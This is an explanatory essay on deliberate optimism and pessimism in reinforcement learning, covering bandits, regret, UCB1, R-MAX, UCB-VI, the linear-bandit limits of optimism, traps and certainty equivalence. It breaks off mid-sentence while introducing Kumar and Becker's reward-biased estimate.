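# Deliberate optimism and pessimism in reinforcement learning, and when biased estimates serve an agent

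## What is a calibrated belief, and why would an agent want anything else?

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies how an agent can learn to act well by trial and error. The agent may be a program that plays a game, steers a robot or picks a treatment for a patient. In each case, it observes its situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and finds itself in a new situation (Steier, 2025, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*). Nobody tells it which action was right, so it has to estimate from past rewards how much reward each action will bring, and then choose.

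Many standard reinforcement learning algorithms take an estimate that fits the data, deliberately raise or lower it, and act on the altered figure, even though one would expect the best agent to be the one with the most accurate estimates. In some settings, these algorithms provably do better than the same algorithms without the alteration. Researchers call raising the estimate optimism and lowering it pessimism, and they make the change larger when the estimate is more uncertain. We first give a simple and rather strong argument that neither should ever help, then look at the cases where they do.

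### Bandits, regret and confidence bounds

The simplest problem in which the question arises is the bandit. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the name to a gambler choosing among several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but pay differently. Each option is called an arm. In every round, the agent picks one arm and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's fixed distribution. The agent does not know these distributions and sees only the reward from the arm it chose. A news site choosing headlines faces this problem, and so does a doctor choosing among treatments for a stream of patients, which was the original application.

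The usual measure is regret, the reward lost by not having taken the best action. Over T rounds, it equals T times the average payoff of the best arm, minus the sum of the average payoffs of the arms the agent chose. Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and another pays 1 with probability 0.5. An agent that pulls the worse arm 30 times in 100 rounds has a regret of 30 × 0.2 = 6, whatever rewards it actually received, because the definition uses average payoffs.

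An agent that always takes the arm with the highest unadjusted estimate makes the greedy choice. The obvious estimate is the sample mean, the arm's average reward so far. Confidence bounds quantify how far to trust that mean, given the number of pulls. For rewards between 0 and 1, Slivkins defines a confidence radius of √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of pulls of that arm and T is the total number of rounds. Adding the radius to the sample mean gives the upper confidence bound, and subtracting it gives the lower one. For any fixed number of pulls, the chance that the true average lies outside the two bounds is at most 2/T⁴.

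With T = 1,000 rounds and 100 pulls, the radius is about 0.37, so a sample mean of 0.6 gives a range from 0.23 to 0.97. Quadrupling the pulls to 400 halves the radius and narrows the range to roughly 0.41 to 0.79. After a single pull, the radius is 3.7, which is wider than the whole scale, so the range excludes no possible value.

The width of that range reflects epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce. This is different from the randomness of the machine. After a million pulls, the gambler knows the payout rate almost exactly but still cannot predict whether the next pull will pay out.

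### When actions change the situation

In a bandit, every round looks like the last. Most tasks are not like that: a move in chess changes the board. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out as five ingredients:

- a set of states, the situations in which the agent may find itself;
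- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action in each state;
- a reward for each action in each state;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay.

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. A bandit is the special case with one state.

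A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each situation, possibly at random. Its value from a given state is the expected discounted total of all rewards from there on, and a value estimate is the agent's approximation of that total. The best policy's values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the average, over possible next states, of the value of the best action there. Someone who knows the transition probabilities and rewards can start from any guess and apply this equation repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less. This is called planning, and it involves no learning. A learner has to apply the same equation to estimates, so an error in one state's estimate spreads to the estimates for all the states that lead to it.

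The source of the data matters as much as the amount. In online learning, the agent gathers new data by acting, so each choice both earns a reward and determines what the agent finds out. In offline learning, it has only a fixed dataset, such as hospital records of what doctors prescribed and how patients fared. What the agent can learn then depends on coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the actions and states that matter. If no doctor ever gave drug B to patients over eighty, no method can determine from the records alone how it would have worked for them.

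### Two ways of being right on average

An estimate can be "right on average" in two senses, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Suppose a slot machine pays 1 with unknown probability θ and 0 otherwise, and a gambler's first pull pays. The sample mean is then 1.0. The sample mean is an unbiased estimate, meaning that whatever θ is, the estimate averages to θ over the datasets that θ could produce. If θ is 0.3, for example, the first pull gives an estimate of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, which averages to 0.3. After one pull, the sample mean is the only unbiased estimate of θ, but a single payout is not enough reason to believe that the machine always pays.

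What the gambler should believe after the pull depends on what seemed plausible before it. Suppose the gambler considered every payout rate θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. This starting distribution is the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each rate by the probability of the observed payout at that rate, so a rate of 0.8 now has four times the weight of a rate of 0.2. Rescaling the weights to add up to one gives the posterior. Its average is ∫θ² dθ divided by ∫θ dθ, both taken from 0 to 1, which is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3.

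The estimate of two in three is calibrated because it is right on average over the possible true rates, given the data seen. If a million machines have payout rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 500,000 of them pay on the first pull. When those 500,000 are pulled again, about 333,000 pay, or two in three. A gambler who had estimated a rate of 1.0 for each of the 500,000 would have been far too high on average.

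Noorbaloochi and Meeden (2015), in *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation*, compare unbiased and Bayes estimates. An unbiased estimate must average out to the true value, whatever that value is, while a Bayes estimate under squared error must equal the posterior average for each possible dataset. They also note the well-known result that an estimate can be both only if its expected squared error is zero. One must therefore choose between them whenever uncertainty remains. The calibrated estimate for the slot machine is 2/3 after a win and 1/3 after a loss, so for a machine with θ = 0.9 it averages 0.63, well below the truth. It is biased in the statistical sense, but it is still the better estimate, because its squared error averaged over the prior is 1/18, compared with 1/6 for the sample mean.

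Gelman (2018), a statistician, goes further and calls unbiased estimation in some settings "an actively bad idea". An unbiased estimator must be correct on average for every possible true value, including wildly improbable ones, and meeting that requirement can distort its estimates. A reader's comment under Gelman's post gives an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Suppose random events arrive at an unknown average rate and we want to estimate the square of that rate. When exactly one event has occurred, the only unbiased estimate is zero, even though that event proves the rate is not zero.

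Calibration's weak point is the prior. If nearly all the machines in the casino rarely pay out, with an average win rate of 0.1, a prior that matches those rates gives an estimate near 0.18 after the first win, and a gambler who starts from a uniform prior and estimates 2/3 is badly off. The prior matters much less with plenty of data. After 90 wins in 100 pulls, the sample mean is 0.90 and the posterior mean under the uniform prior is 0.89. The problem is therefore limited to options with little data, which are the ones that optimism and pessimism treat differently.

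So "biased" can mean two different things. Moving the estimate from 1.0 to 2/3 introduces bias but improves the belief. Moving it from 2/3 to 0.9 or 0.4 makes the belief uncalibrated, and only this second kind of bias needs to be justified.

### The case for accuracy

The argument against taking that step starts with an agent that has to choose one action. The agent assigns a probability p(h) to each hypothesis h about the world, and u(a, h) is the reward from action a if h is true. The reward depends on the action and the world, not on what the agent believes. The expected reward of a, written U(a, p), is the sum of p(h) × u(a, h) over all hypotheses.

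Let p be the agent's probabilities and U(x, p) the expected reward of action x under p. Let a be the action with the highest expected reward under p. Suppose the agent replaces p with altered probabilities q and chooses b, the action that looks best under q. Because a is the best action under p, U(b, p) ≤ U(a, p). The agent therefore cannot expect, under p, to gain from switching to any q.

Suppose an agent has to choose between the new machine, which has paid once, and a machine with a known payout rate of 0.7. A calibrated agent estimates the new machine's rate at 0.67, so it takes the known one. An agent that acts on an estimate of 1.0 takes the new machine and gives up 0.03 in expectation. If the known rate had been 0.6, both agents would have taken the new machine, and the inflated estimate would have done no harm. In a single choice, altering a calibrated estimate can at best leave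 the expected payout unchanged.

An agent that does not know in advance which choice it will face has a stronger reason not to distort its estimates. If the known rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, an agent that acts on q instead of p chooses wrongly whenever that rate falls between the two, and its expected loss is (q − p)²/2. Acting on 1.0 instead of 2/3 gives an expected loss of about 0.056 per choice, and the expected loss is zero only when q = p. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein uses a theorem of M. J. Schervish to draw the general lesson that a pragmatically rational agent will measure the loss from a degree of belief with a strictly proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, the agent expects the penalty to be smallest when the figure being scored is its own degree of belief. Which strictly proper rule is right depends on the decisions the agent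 will face.

A companion result favours gathering more evidence, which is different from altering beliefs. An agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retraces a proof of this that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 and that Frank Ramsey, Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had each anticipated in some form. Suppose the agent must choose between an untried machine, with a uniform prior over its payout rate, and one with a known rate of 0.6. Without further information, it takes the known machine and expects 0.6. If it can first watch one free pull of the untried machine, there is a 50% chance that the machine pays, in which case the agent raises its estimate of that machine's rate to 2/3 and switches. Otherwise it stays with the known machine. Before watching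 the pull, it therefore expects 0.633.

Both results concern what the agent can expect by its own probabilities, and neither shows that those probabilities match the world. If the machine's true rate is 0.9, the gambler who believed 1.0 without good reason does better than the one with a more careful estimate. Calibration partly solves this problem. When the agent's probabilities are right on average over the situations it meets, it gets, on average, the reward it expects, and no distortion of the same evidence will do better across those situations.

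### What the argument assumes

The proof assumes that the agent makes only one decision, that this decision doesn't affect later data, that the agent can compute whatever it needs, and that its goal is to maximize average reward. Each of these assumptions fails fairly often in reinforcement learning.

Suppose the agent now has five rounds to play on the same two machines, the untried one and the 0.6 one, with no free look. A greedy agent compares 0.5 with 0.6, plays the known machine every time, learns nothing and expects 3.0 coins. An agent that tries the unknown machine first, and then stays with whichever looks better, expects 0.5 + 4 × 0.633 = 3.03. With twenty rounds, its advantage grows to about half a coin. Trying the unknown machine is the better choice, despite its lower expected reward on the first pull, because it provides information the agent can use in later rounds. The agent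 can work this out by looking ahead, without inflating its beliefs.

Looking ahead is the computationally demanding part. A Markov decision process with 1,000 states and 10 actions has ten million transition probabilities, and an ideal agent would maintain a posterior over all of them and work out how every possible observation would change it. Practical learners keep much cruder estimates, often one number per action in each state, and that number may be closer to the sample mean of 1.0 than to the calibrated 2/3. The proof applies to an agent's calibrated probabilities and does not extend to rough estimates used in their place.

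Steier points out that regret is an average-case measure, suited to settings that tolerate occasional mistakes. A clinical trial cannot give patients a harmful drug for thousands of rounds while an algorithm learns, and a self-driving car has to work from the start. Designers can account for some of this by giving disasters larger penalties in the rewards. But people in such settings often want a guarantee that holds whatever the truth turns out to be, which good average performance across the possible truths does not provide.

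Three techniques address these gaps. When choices determine later data and exact lookahead takes too much computation, an optimistic agent picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound, so that it tries actions it knows little about. When only an old dataset and rough estimates from it are available, a pessimistic agent picks the action with the highest lower confidence bound, so that a few lucky outcomes don't decide its choice. When the goal is guaranteed performance rather than good average performance, robust planning chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across a set of plausible models.

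## Why does overrating the unknown help an agent explore?

A gambler has tried two slot machines. Machine A paid out on 5 of 10 pulls, and machine B on 0 of 2. Their sample means are 0.5 and 0, so a greedy gambler will choose A forever, because A's mean can never fall to 0 after a payout and B's mean can't change unless the gambler pulls B.

Two blanks are weak evidence, though. A machine that pays 80% of the time starts with two blanks once in 25 cases. If A really pays half the time, a greedy gambler then gives up about 0.3 coins per round for as long as the game lasts, so the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

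Calibrated estimates alone do not fix this. With a uniform prior, the posterior average is 1/4 for B and 1/2 for A, so a greedy agent still chooses A, even though there is a one in eight chance that B pays out more than half the time.

### The UCB1 rule

The best-known remedy is a rule called UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) introduced in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. The agent pulls every arm once. After that, it always pulls the arm with the highest score, where

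score = sample mean + √(2 ln t / n).

Here t is the number of pulls so far on all arms together and n is the number on this arm. The score is an upper confidence bound, with the pulls so far in place of the total number of rounds. For the two machines above, and supposing that B keeps drawing blanks, the rule plays out like this:

| Pulls so far | A's record | A's score | B's record | B's score | Next pull |
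|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 of 10 | 1.20 | 0 of 2 | 1.58 | B |
| 13 | 5 of 10 | 1.22 | 0 of 3 | 1.31 | B |
| 14 | 5 of 10 | 1.23 | 0 of 4 | 1.15 | A |

The agent pulls B two more times, gets no reward either time, and switches to A. Each arm's score rises slowly while the agent is pulling the other, because ln t grows, so the agent keeps returning to B, but at longer and longer intervals. If A gives a reward half the time and B never does, setting the two scores equal gives about 62 pulls of B in the first 10,000 rounds and about 108 in the first million.

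All the scores in the table are above 1, the most that either machine can pay per pull, so B's score of 1.58 cannot be its average payout. The agent uses the scores to choose which arm to pull next, but they are useless as forecasts. Capping them at 1 would keep them within the possible range, but A and B would then tie at the start, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the one it knows less about.

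### Why the errors get corrected

It is not obvious that acting on such inflated numbers should work. The proof rests on one short step. Suppose that every arm's true average lies between its lower and upper confidence bounds. Then three things hold:

- the best arm's true average is no higher than the best arm's upper bound;
- the best arm's upper bound is no higher than the chosen arm's upper bound, because the agent chose the arm with the highest one;
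- the chosen arm's true average is no lower than its own lower bound.

It follows that the regret of the choice, which is the best arm's average minus the chosen arm's, is at most the width of the chosen arm's interval, 2√(2 ln t / n). The agent can lose a lot on a pull only if it knew little about the arm, and the pull then narrows that arm's interval.

An agent that chooses its own data can tolerate overrating an arm, but not underrating it. If an arm's score is too high, the agent pulls it, and the resulting data bring the score down. But the agent avoids an arm whose estimate is too low, so it gets no data to correct the mistake, which can last forever, as it did with machine B.

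The same step limits how many times the agent can choose a worse arm. If an arm's true average is Δ below the best, the agent can choose it only while the interval is at least Δ wide, which requires n to be at most 8 ln t / Δ². Once n exceeds this limit, the agent can't choose the arm again until ln t has grown enough to raise the limit to n.

It remains to deal with the rounds in which some bound fails. The radius grows with ln t so that failures become rare quickly enough. At round t, for any given number of pulls, the chance that an arm's sample mean is too high by more than the radius is at most 1/t⁴, and likewise for too low. Auer and colleagues add up these chances over all rounds and all possible numbers of pulls, and the total comes to no more than π²/3, or about 3.3 extra pulls per arm. The expected regret after T rounds is therefore at most

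8 ln T × (sum of 1/Δ over the worse arms) + (1 + π²/3) × (sum of Δ over the worse arms).

With two arms that pay 0.7 and 0.5, this comes to about 461 coins over 100,000 rounds. An agent that picks at random would lose 10,000. Over a million rounds the bound is about 553, so ten times as many rounds add only 92 coins. Over 1,000 rounds the bound is useless because it allows more pulls of the worse arm than there are rounds.

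The formula divides by Δ, so it becomes very large when Δ is tiny, even though each pull of an arm nearly as good as the best one loses little reward. Adding up interval widths instead avoids the division. The widths shrink as 1/√n, and their sum over T rounds with K arms is at most about 4√(2KT ln T), whatever the gaps are. The average loss per round therefore goes to zero on every problem. Chen and colleagues give a bound of this kind and note that no algorithm can improve on its worst-case growth by more than logarithmic factors.

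### How close this comes to the best possible

Before UCB1, Lai and Robbins (1985) proved in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* that if a rule does reasonably well on every problem, its regret must grow at least logarithmically in the long run. The condition excludes rules such as always pulling the first arm, which has zero regret whenever that arm is best. If an agent pulls an inferior arm too rarely, its data could almost as easily have come from a problem in which that arm is best. The agent would behave in much the same way on that problem and lose heavily, so it has to keep checking the arm to do well on both.

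The required number of checks is ln n divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two arms' payoffs differ. For payout rates of 0.5 and 0.7, this is 11.5 ln n, or about 132 pulls of the worse machine in 100,000 rounds. The proof for UCB1 gives an upper limit of about 2,300. Much of the difference arises because that limit is loose. When both sample means are close to the true values, the two machines' scores balance at around 500 pulls of the worse one, which is still almost four times the minimum. Auer and colleagues also give a more complicated rule, UCB2, whose guaranteed limit they can bring close to 12.5 ln n for the same machines.

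Lai and Robbins also had an optimistic rule, and theirs reaches the minimum exactly in the limit. At each stage, the leader is the arm with the best sample mean among those with a fair share of the pulls. The rule takes the arms in turn, pulling an arm if its upper confidence bound is at least as high as the leader's mean and pulling the leader otherwise. Two years later, Lai showed in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* that a class of such rules is also asymptotically optimal on a Bayesian measure, which averages over a prior.

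These early bounds were generally hard to compute, required knowing the family of payoff distributions in advance, and had guarantees that held only in the limit. Auer and colleagues found a one-line formula with a guarantee that holds after any number of rounds, for any payoffs between 0 and 1, although the guarantee has a larger constant.

An agent can also get logarithmic regret without optimism by using an ε-greedy rule, which picks an arm at random with probability ε and otherwise makes the greedy choice. With a constant ε, regret grows linearly, because the agent keeps wasting a fixed share of its pulls. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t, regret is logarithmic. Auer and colleagues compared ε-greedy with optimistic methods on seven problems with 2 or 10 machines, averaging over 100 runs of 100,000 pulls each. A well-tuned ε-greedy rule almost always performed best. It did worse on two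 of the ten-machine problems, because it spreads its random pulls evenly over arms that are clearly bad and arms that are nearly good.

The rule needed careful tuning. No single setting worked across the problems, so the researchers searched for a good one on each. They also gave the rule the true gap between the best and second-best arm, which a real gambler would not know. With a poor setting, performance fell off quickly. A variant of UCB1 that takes each arm's variance into account did about as well as the tuned rule in most cases without this tuning or information, although the researchers could not prove a regret bound for it. So the main practical advantage of optimism in bandits is that it produces a reasonable amount of exploration without tuning.

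Optimism can also help people who run adaptive experiments and want to estimate afterwards how good each arm was. The ordinary confidence intervals can fail if chance determined how often the agent tried each arm. Thompson sampling, a popular rule that draws a random plausible value for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw, has this problem when two arms are equally good. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, prove that a suitable optimistic bonus removes it. The bonus outweighs the chance fluctuations in the sample means, so the best arms get nearly equal shares of the pulls and the ordinary intervals become valid as the experiment grows. The drawback is that the agent pulls the worse arms somewhat more often, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes.

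The first optimistic pull is worth making only if enough rounds are left, which the score does not take into account. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, consider a choice between an option that returns between 0.7 and 0.8 and one that returns between 0.2 and 0.85. An optimist takes the second, because 0.85 is more than 0.8. If all values in each range are equally likely, the first try returns 0.225 less on average than the other option would. Suppose one try reveals the second option's return, and the first option is worth 0.75. The second has about a 15% chance of being better, and if it is, the average gain is 0.05 per round, so trying it makes up for the expected loss only if the agent can use what it learned for about 30 more rounds. Sunehag and Hutter defend the optimist's choice for an agent that faces a long series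 of such decisions, and they loosen the usual axioms of rational choice to permit it.

### Optimism over many steps

A simpler form of optimism needs no confidence bounds. The agent starts with every estimate too high and lets experience bring it down. Suppose the gambler credits each machine with five imaginary wins in five imaginary pulls. With the real pulls added, A has 10 wins in 15 pulls, or 0.67, and B has 5 in 7, or 0.71, so the gambler tries B again. If that pull loses, B's estimate drops to 0.63 and the gambler goes back to A.

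Such optimistic initial values wear off. After five real blanks, B's estimate would fall to 0.5, and if A keeps paying half the time, A's estimate stays just above that, so B gets no more pulls. A machine that really pays 80% of the time has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of five blanks in a row, compared with 1 in 25 for two, so the head start makes a permanent mistake much rarer but does not rule it out. UCB1 does rule it out, because its ln t term keeps growing slowly.

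The bigger difficulty in a Markov decision process is that the agent may have to travel to learn anything new. Suppose that reaching an unknown place takes 20 correct steps in a row, with two possible actions at each step, and that a wrong step ends the attempt. An agent that chooses actions at random gets there about once in a million attempts. It needs a reason to head for the unknown place from the first step.

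An agent at the entrance of a corridor can take 1 coin and end the episode, or walk through four rooms to a door it has never opened. It knows that the rooms pay nothing, but the door might pay up to 10 coins. The discount factor is 0.9. Suppose a designer adds an optimistic bonus of 10 only to opening the door. The agent would certainly open the door if it were in the fourth room. But at the entrance it estimates the value of walking at 0, so it takes the coin and never reaches the fourth room.

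The agent has to include the bonus in its planning. If it treats the 10 as a reward and applies the Bellman equation backwards from the door, being in the fourth room is worth 10, the third 9, the second 8.1 and the first 7.29, and setting off from the entrance is worth 6.56. That is more than 1 coin, so the agent sets off. If the door turns out to have no reward and the bonus shrinks as 10/√n after n openings, the agent makes the trip about 44 times before the value of setting off drops below 1 coin. Passing bonuses back in this way lets an agent plan to explore, but it also means that a generous bonus on a worthless door can lead to many wasted trips.

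R-MAX, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, applies this idea in a simple form. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until the count reaches a fixed threshold, the agent assumes that the action leads to an imaginary state that gives the highest possible reward at every step from then on. After that, it uses the observed frequencies of the action's outcomes instead. The agent plans with this partly imaginary model and follows the plan.

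The argument that it works resembles the one for bandits. If the plan keeps to actions the agent knows well, the model is accurate there, so the plan earns about as much as the model predicts. Since the model overrates everything else, no other plan can be much better. If the plan instead has a fair chance of reaching an unfamiliar action, the agent soon tries it and the count for that action goes up. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a threshold of 50 tries, that can happen at most 500,000 times, so the agent can spend only a limited time learning instead of doing well.

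A graded bonus makes better use of the data than a threshold. Chen and colleagues analyse UCB-VI, an algorithm Azar and colleagues published in 2017, for tasks that come in episodes of H steps with a reward of at most 1 per step. All value estimates start at H, the highest possible total. Before each episode, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from its counts, then calculates values backwards from the last step. The value of each action in each state is the reward, plus the estimated average value of the next state, plus a bonus, with the sum capped at H. In the simplest version, the bonus is proportional to H/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state at that step. Since the rewards are known, the bonus covers only the agent's uncertainty about where the action leads, which matters more when a lot of reward is still to come.

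The same regret argument applies here. As long as the bonuses are large enough to cover the estimation errors, the planned value of an episode is at least the best achievable value, so the agent's loss is at most the planned value minus its policy's true value. That difference comes mainly from the bonuses along the agent's path. An episode with a large loss must therefore pass through unfamiliar parts of the environment, which the agent then knows a little better.

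With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps each, the total regret grows as √(SAH³K), apart from logarithmic factors, once K is large. No algorithm can do better in the worst case. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that, in the long run, an optimistic agent that has to reach every state through its own actions needs about as much data as one that can use a simulator to try any action in any state on demand.

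However, the guarantee for UCB-VI becomes optimal only after about S³AH³ episodes, which is 32 billion for a small task with 100 states (S), 4 actions (A) and 20 steps (H). Later algorithms reduced this number, and Steier gives the rate that researchers have since settled on, about SAH³/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best. For the same task, coming within 1 coin of the best total takes about 3 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

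All of these methods count visits, which stops working when there are too many states for the agent to see any of them twice. *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead describes each state and action by d numerical features and fits the values by regression. The bonus is large when the features are unlike those the agent has seen. The regression target for each step is the observed reward plus the optimistic value of the next state, so the bonuses again carry back to earlier steps. Regret depends on d, not on the number of states. The proof needs the strong assumption that the fitted formula can exactly represent the values one step earlier when they are computed from any optimistic value function of this kind.

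The same principle works in planning, where the trials are simulated. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) reports that in 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári extended upper confidence bounds to searching a tree of possible moves, with great success in programs that play Go. An agent can also build optimism into how it fits a model to the data, instead of adding it to the values afterwards.

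### When the most informative action is a bad one

An optimistic agent tries only actions that might be the best. In an ordinary bandit, this restriction loses nothing important, because pulling an arm gives information about that arm alone. When one arm's payoff also carries information about other arms, an agent may do better by pulling an arm it knows is poor.

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, show how much reward this can lose in a linear bandit. Each arm is a list of known numbers, here two, and its average reward is θ₁ times the first number plus θ₂ times the second. The agent does not know θ₁ or θ₂. The arms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1 − ε, 2ε), and the true values are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0. With ε = 0.01, the third arm is (0.99, 0.02), and the three arms have average rewards of 1, 0 and 0.99. Each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of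 1.

The agent soon learns that θ₁ is close to 1 and that the second arm is no good. It still has to decide between the first and the third. A little algebra shows that the third arm is better only if θ₂ is more than half of θ₁, so the question is whether θ₂ is above or below 0.5. There are two ways to find out:

- The agent can pull the second arm, whose average payoff is θ₂ itself. It has to tell 0 from 0.5, which takes about 8 ln n pulls over n rounds. Each pull costs a whole coin, so over a million rounds it loses about 111 coins.
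- The agent can compare the first and third arms directly. It then has to detect a difference of 0.01 in noise a hundred times as large. Each pull of the third arm costs only 0.01, but the agent needs so many that it loses about 200 ln n, or 2,760 coins.

These figures come from Lattimore and Szepesvári's formulas for the limit as the number of rounds goes to infinity, so they are only a rough guide at a million rounds. But the better way is clear, and an optimistic agent takes the other one. It stops pulling the second arm when that arm's upper confidence bound falls below 1. With a radius of √(2 ln n / pulls), that takes about 2 ln n pulls, or 28 in a million rounds. By then the agent can be confident that θ₂ is less than 1, but to be equally confident that θ₂ is less than 0.5, it would need an interval half as wide, and so four times as many pulls. It therefore stops pulling the useful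 arm too early and spends the remaining rounds on the slow comparison.

Widening the confidence intervals would make the agent play the second arm for longer, but it does not fix the problem in general. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that, however wide the intervals are, the third arm can be changed so that the agent still stops playing the second arm too early. The optimist's regret then grows in proportion to 1/ε as ε shrinks, while the best possible regret stays the same, so the ratio between the two grows without bound. Thompson sampling fails on the same example for much the same reason.

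The problem seems to be that an optimistic agent plans as if the most favourable plausible world were the real one. This treats the world as already known, so the agent sees no value in information. It might try a drug that could cure the patient, but it has no reason to order a blood test that would only show which drug to use.

Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that optimism is close to optimal in the worst case over all linear bandits, but falls short on particular problems that are easier than the worst case, where a more efficient strategy exists. Their own algorithm roughly estimates the gaps between the best arm's expected reward and the others', works out which pulls would identify the best arm with the least regret, and makes those pulls, but they call it "extraordinarily naive".

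Bian and Tan (2024), in *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits*, ran this three-armed example for a million rounds, with ε at 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 and ten runs per algorithm. Their methods, which weigh an arm's estimated shortfall against the uncertainty in its payoff, did much better than LinUCB, the standard optimistic algorithm for linear bandits, and better than Thompson sampling. The best of them about matched information-directed sampling, which chooses actions by comparing squared expected loss with information gained. The weakness therefore shows up well before the limit, at least on a problem built to expose it.

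### Traps

The second failure is more serious. Every regret argument above relies on the agent being able to try again. The agent overrates an arm, pulls it, loses at most a coin and corrects its estimate. If a single action can do permanent harm, the agent corrects its estimate too late.

Sunehag and Hutter discuss an example of Hutter's from 2005. An agent has two actions and could be in either of two worlds. In one world, the first action leads to hell, where the reward is the lowest possible forever, and the second leads to heaven, where it is the highest possible forever. In the other world, the outcomes are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in before it acts.

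With rewards from 0 to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, heaven is worth 100 and hell is worth 0. An optimist rates both actions at 100, picks one, and goes to hell in one of the two worlds. But no other agent can do better in both. An agent that takes the first action with probability p has an expected return of 100(1 − p) in one world and 100p in the other, so it can't guarantee an expected return above 50. The example therefore counts against the hope that any learning agent, optimistic or not, could guarantee a good result in every possible world.

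A third action, known to pay 0.9 forever and so worth 90, shows what optimism in particular does wrong. An agent that gives the two worlds equal probability expects 50 from either risky action, so it takes the safe one. An optimist takes a risky action instead, because each would bring 100 in its favourable world. In a bandit the same choice would be harmless, since the agent could switch to the safe arm after one bad round.

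An agent can meet a theoretical guarantee despite this kind of disaster. Many guarantees limit how often an agent acts much worse than the best policy available from its current situation. In hell all policies are equally bad, so an agent there never makes another mistake by this standard. Sunehag and Hutter observe that an agent could meet such a guarantee by destroying itself at the first opportunity.

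Researchers usually rule out traps by assuming that the agent can always recover, so that whatever it has done so far, the best achievable future is as good as before. The episodes in UCB-VI have a similar effect, because the agent starts afresh after H steps and a trap can spoil only one episode. Such assumptions are reasonable for a video game or a simulator, which somebody can reset, but they describe a hospital or a chemical plant poorly.

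Where the assumption fails, Sunehag and Hutter suggest having a pessimist first rule out every action that leads to disaster in at least one world the agent considers possible. An optimist then chooses among the remaining actions. This works well when the safe third action is available, because the pessimist rules out both risky actions and the agent collects its 90.

In the original example, the proposal doesn't help the agent. Each action leads to hell in one of the worlds, so the pessimist rules out both, and the agent has to put them back and choose anyway. Even when some actions remain, the best one may not be among them, and any guarantee for the optimist then covers only those that remain. The proposal also depends heavily on which worlds the agent considers possible. If it considers enough of them, almost every action is disastrous in at least one, however far-fetched, and an agent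 that rules out any action that might be disastrous would soon have none left.

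## Why can honest model-fitting mislead an agent that chooses its own data?

UCB1 leaves each arm's sample mean unchanged and adds a bonus only when it compares arms. In 1982, the control theorists P. R. Kumar and A. Becker published an older form of optimism, which changes the estimate itself. They wanted to repair certainty equivalence, a natural method for controlling an unknown system. The agent finds the model that makes the data so far most likely, acts as if that model were true, and refits it as more data arrive. An agent that does this can settle on a wrong model and never leave it.

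### How the agent gets stuck

Suppose an agent has two levers. It knows that lever A pays 1 coin half the time. It is considering two models of lever B, which pays 1 coin with probability 0.4 under one model and 0.8 under the other. The agent has no data yet, so both models fit equally well.

If the agent starts with the 0.4 model, it pulls A. Both models assign the same probabilities to A's payouts, so even a million pulls of A cannot show which model is right. If B pays 0.8, the agent loses 0.3 coins per round and never finds out. An agent that starts with the 0.8 model pulls B and gets evidence about what it pays.

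The agent with the 0.8 model is better off, but it can still wrongly abandon B. A blank from B has probability 0.6 under the 0.4 model and 0.2 under the 0.8 model, so after a blank on the first pull, the 0.4 model fits three times as well. The agent then switches to A and never pulls B again, so the ratio stays at three. If B really pays 0.8, the first pull is a blank one time in five, and a bad run later can also make the agent switch. Overall, it wrongly gives up on B about 46% of the time in this case. If B really pays 0.4, the agent's mistake is temporary, because it keeps pulling B until the data favor the 0.4 model.

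Calibrated beliefs do not prevent this, just as they did not with the two slot machines. After one pull of B that pays nothing, an agent that started with even odds on the two models values B at 0.5, the same as A, and may never pull B again.

Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) trace the history of this problem in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*. In 1974 Mandl proved that certainty equivalence finds the true model if any two models disagree about the results of every action in every state. Lever A breaks that condition. In 1979 Borkar and Varaiya showed that without it, the fitted model ends up right about the actions the agent keeps taking but may be wrong about the rest.

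Kumar and Becker noticed that the surviving errors never make the agent overestimate the best it could do. Write θ for a model and J(θ) for the highest long-run average reward that any policy could earn if θ were true. The agent follows the best policy for its fitted model, so it expects to earn J(fitted). The model is right about that policy, so the agent does earn J(fitted). Since no policy can earn more than J(true), J(fitted) ≤ J(true). Underestimates can persist, as with the agent stuck on lever A, which thinks that 0.5 is the best available when it could be getting 0.8.

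### Tilting the fit

Kumar and Becker's remedy is to pick the model θ that maximises

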